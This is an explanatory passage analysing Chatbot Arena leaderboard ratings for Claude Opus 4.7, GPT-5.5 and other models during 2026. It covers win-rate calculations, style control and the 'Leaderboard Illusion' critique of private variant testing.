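Arena added Gemini 3.1 Pro to its text leaderboard on 19 February, Opus 4.7 on 17 April and GPT-5.5, at high effort, on 27 April (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reports that GPT-5.5 ranked seventh for text and ninth for web development that day, while Claude Opus models held the top places in most categories.

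LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* (2026) lists text ratings from the following day. The two highest were 1,503 and 1,501, both for models with thinking on, presumably Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. A two-point gap gives the higher-rated model an expected win rate of 50.3%, so voters had no clear favorite.

The May figures in the table below cover coding prompts, which Arena rates separately. They come from Arena (2026) for 14 May and DataLearner's *LMArena Coding Arena 代码能力排行榜* (2026) for 28 May. The last row is from Arena's web development board in early June. Ratings can't be compared across boards, but the gaps between models on each board can.

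| Date (2026) | Board | Opus 4.7, thinking | Compared with | Expected win rate for Opus 4.7 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May | Text, coding prompts | 1,563 | GPT-5.4, high effort: 1,527 | 55.2 |
| 28 May | Text, coding prompts | 1,555 ±9 (5,578 votes) | Opus 4.6, thinking: 1,551 ±7 (8,335 votes) | 50.6 |
| 5 June | Web development | 1,567 | Qwen3.7 Max: 1,537 | 54.3 |

Opus 4.7 ranked first on 28 May, four points ahead of Opus 4.6. The margin of error for that difference is √(9² + 7²), or about 11 points, so the two models were statistically tied. The eight-point fall in Opus 4.7's rating during May was also within its margin of error.

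The figures for 14 May and 5 June come from Arena's lists of the best models at each price. The highest-rated model with a known price is always on such a list, because no cheaper model is rated higher. So Opus 4.7 was first among the priced models on both dates, and GPT-5.5 could have been ahead of it only if Arena had no price for GPT-5.5. 5 June was the last day before Arena added Opus 4.8.

On 12 May, Arena began counting votes from a new source. Since March it had been turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. The votes from these battles come from longer conversations, with harder prompts and more coding. Arena corrected for two biases in them. Voters favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena then gradually added the votes from March to May,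 so ratings from early May and June are based on somewhat different kinds of conversation.

By 23 July, Claude Fable 5 led the text leaderboard, followed by Opus 4.6 with thinking, Opus 4.7 with thinking and Opus 4.6 without thinking (MUFG, *The Evolution of Global AI LM Rankings*, 2026). GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were not in the top five.

Mythos Preview does not appear in Arena's log because it wasn't public, so the site couldn't offer it to voters. The nearest substitute is Fable 5, a model of the same class. It joined on 10 June and took first place, but by November it was only three rating points above Opus 4.7. On the tests in the earlier sections, Mythos Preview was often ten percentage points or more ahead of Opus 4.7. The scales are different, but the comparison suggests that voters would have seen much less difference between the two models.

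### Which ranks overlap

Arena (2026) put Opus 4.7 with thinking ninth on the text board on 18 November. The table below uses a slightly earlier list, from before Gemini 4 Neon joined, so each rank is one place higher. By then Arena had begun to label the thinking versions "High". The margins are 95% intervals, and the last column shows the ranks each model could hold given those margins.

| Model | Rank | Rating | Votes | Possible ranks |
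|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 6 | 1,503 ±3 | 84,375 | 3–11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, thinking | 8 | 1,501 ±4 | 64,260 | 3–14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 1,496 ±3 | 89,177 | 6–20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 1,494 ±4 | 65,309 | 7–21 |
| Highest-rated OpenAI model | 23 | 1,485 ±4 | 43,925 | 13–34 |

The ranges of possible ranks are consistent with how the models' score intervals overlap. The interval for Opus 4.7 with thinking runs from 1,497 to 1,505. Only two models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have intervals entirely above it, so its best possible rank is third. It would rank 14th if every model whose interval touches its own were also better.

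All four Opus entries have overlapping ranges. Opus 4.7 scores seven points higher with thinking than without, and this difference is probably real despite the slight overlap, because its margin of error is about 5.7 points. The difference is also tiny, giving the thinking version an expected win rate of 51.0% against the version without thinking. Extra reasoning helped Opus 4.7 much more on Humanity's Last Exam, so most Arena voters evidently don't ask questions where it makes a visible difference.

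Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are tied on the text board, both with thinking and without it, after seven months and more than 60,000 votes for each version. On SWE-bench Pro, by contrast, Opus 4.7 gained almost 11 points.

GPT-5.5 was rated no higher than 1,485, the highest rating of any OpenAI model, so Opus 4.7 with thinking was at least 16 points ahead of it. A 16-point lead is clearly more than chance, but it means winning only about 52 votes in 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro wasn't in the top 14, so it was rated no higher than the 14th-place model, which had 1,493 on 18 November.

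### Why GPT-5.5 did worse with voters

A stronger model can only win extra votes on prompts where users can see that its answer is better. In November 2025, Arena classified about a third of its prompts as hard and just 5.5% as expert-level. If two models answer 90% of prompts equally well and the better one wins 80% of the votes on the rest, its overall win rate is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 80% = 53%, a lead of only 21 rating points. If users slightly preferred the other model's writing on the easy prompts, giving the better model 46% of those votes instead of 50%, it would end up behind.

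GPT-5.5's clearest advantage over Opus 4.7 was in long command-line tasks, where a program checks the result. Voters on Chatbot Arena's text leaderboard instead compare two answers, perhaps after a few turns of conversation, and usually have no quick way to check a claim about tax law or anatomy. Clear writing, tone and length therefore influence the outcome more.

GPT-5.5's tendency to give confident wrong answers is a less convincing explanation. Voters who don't check an answer can't mark it down for being wrong, and may well prefer it to an honest refusal. Opus 4.7 declined to answer far more often than GPT-5.5 on AA-Omniscience, which should have lost it votes.

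Effort probably doesn't explain much either. Arena tested GPT-5.5 at high, while OpenAI and Artificial Analysis used xhigh. But if thinking as a whole adds seven points to Opus 4.7's score, one more effort level is unlikely to add 16 to GPT-5.5's.

Two Anthropic models also rank differently in user votes and on tests. Opus 4.8, the next model after Opus 4.7, beat it by 4.9 percentage points on SWE-bench Pro. But on 22 October, LLM Reference listed Opus 4.8 at 1,482, about 20 points below Opus 4.7's rating in November.

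*GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* treats human preference as a measure of what models are like to work with. That seems to slightly overstate what the text board measures, because most people there have read only a few answers before they vote.

On Arena's web development board, two models each build a website to the user's request, and the user votes after seeing both. Arena shows the websites even when they contain errors, according to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, so a voter can notice a broken button. Opus 4.7 ranked first on this board too. That result is harder to attribute to a pleasant writing style, although an attractive design still wins votes and voters can miss faults in the code behind the page.

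### What style control adjusts for

Long, heavily formatted answers tend to win votes, so Arena's default text ranking includes a correction called style control. Li and colleagues describe four features that it measures in each pair of answers: the length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For length, the measure is

length difference = (length of A − length of B)/(length of A + length of B)

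The division makes the difference relative, so a 20-token gap counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

Arena then adds these measures to the Bradley-Terry calculation, which estimates the effect of each measure along with the strength of each model. If longer answers win more often whichever model writes them, the calculation attributes those wins to length rather than to the models. Li and colleagues found that length had by far the largest effect.

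When the method was first applied, two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose and tied for first place on hard prompts.

The correction may go too far. Some long answers are better because they are long, for example when a model sets out its reasoning on a difficult question. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish useful length from padding, and they propose randomized trials to measure the effect properly.

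Style control still changes models' scores by more than the gaps between them. On 22 October, Claude Opus 5 at max effort ranked 13th with style control, scoring 1,491, according to LLM Reference, and fourth on Arena's list without it, scoring 1,508.

Style control seems to raise Opus 4.7's rating. The model was at 1,501 in November with style control. In October, it was outside the top ten without style control, even with thinking on, so its rating was 1,491 or lower. Its answers were probably shorter or plainer than competing models' answers.

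Neither Opus 4.7 nor any OpenAI model was in the uncorrected top ten, so the uncorrected votes could have favored either Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The default ranking shows only that voters preferred Opus 4.7 after an adjustment for length and formatting. Arena publishes no style-controlled version of the web development board, so Opus 4.7's first place there came without that adjustment.

### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

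*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., April 2025), the best-known criticism of Chatbot Arena, reports that some companies privately tested many variants of a model before release and published only the best result. Arena had not disclosed that it allowed this.

Testing several variants and keeping the highest rating raises scores even if all the variants are equally good. With about 4,000 votes, a rating has a margin of roughly ±10 points, or a standard error of five. If a company tests ten identical variants, luck alone will make the highest rating about eight points too high on average. A company that can test only one variant doesn't get this increase. If the variants do differ, the company also learns which style Arena's voters like.

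Singh and colleagues also found that access to Arena's data was unequal. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of it, 68 times the combined share of leading academic and non-profit laboratories such as Stanford, Princeton and the Allen Institute for AI. Private testing was one cause. Arena also showed the companies' closed models to voters more often than models with publicly available weights, and removed fewer of the closed models from the site.

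Singh and colleagues tested how much Arena data helps by training models on mixtures with different shares of it, keeping the total amount of training fixed. A moderate share improved performance on ArenaHard, a test based on Arena prompts, by an estimated 112%, but helped little on other tasks. This is good evidence that a company can train for Arena-style prompts without making its model better in general. It is weaker evidence about the live rankings, because ArenaHard doesn't use human voters.

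Unequal access to data matters less for the models compared here than for those from small laboratories, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all among the four favored companies. It might help explain why a university's model ranks far below theirs, but it doesn't obviously favor Opus 4.7 over GPT-5.5. One of the three companies may still have made better use of its data than the others.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes more broadly from this research that preference rankings measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions, not how well a model handles long tasks with real consequences. The near-tie between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on the text board supports that view, as does the low rating of Opus 4.8.

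Arena has changed several of its rules since the paper came out. On 17 September 2025, it began removing votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. The next day, it began marking a model's score "preliminary" if the model had been tested anonymously before its release. The mark stays until enough new votes arrive. In its log, Arena doesn't connect either change to the criticism, but the "preliminary" mark directly addresses the lucky-variant problem.

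New votes also dilute the effect. If 4,000 of Opus 4.7's 64,260 votes had come from a lucky variant rated eight points too high, they would have raised its November rating by only about half a point. The mark doesn't address unequal access to the data, or variants that a company chose because voters really liked their style.

In June 2026, Arena opened a separate leaderboard for agents. It ranks models partly by what happens during real tasks, such as whether users download the files or complain about the result. Arena added GPT-5.5 on 11 June and Opus 4.7 on 6 July.

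### Opus 4.7's place now

On 22 November 2026, Arena ranked Opus 4.7 tenth of 427 models with thinking on, at 1,501, and 14th with thinking off, at 1,494. Gemini 4 Carbon was first at 1,527. These scores imply that Opus 4.7 with thinking would win about 46% of votes against Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.2, which is far stronger on task tests, scored only one point higher than Opus 4.7 with thinking.
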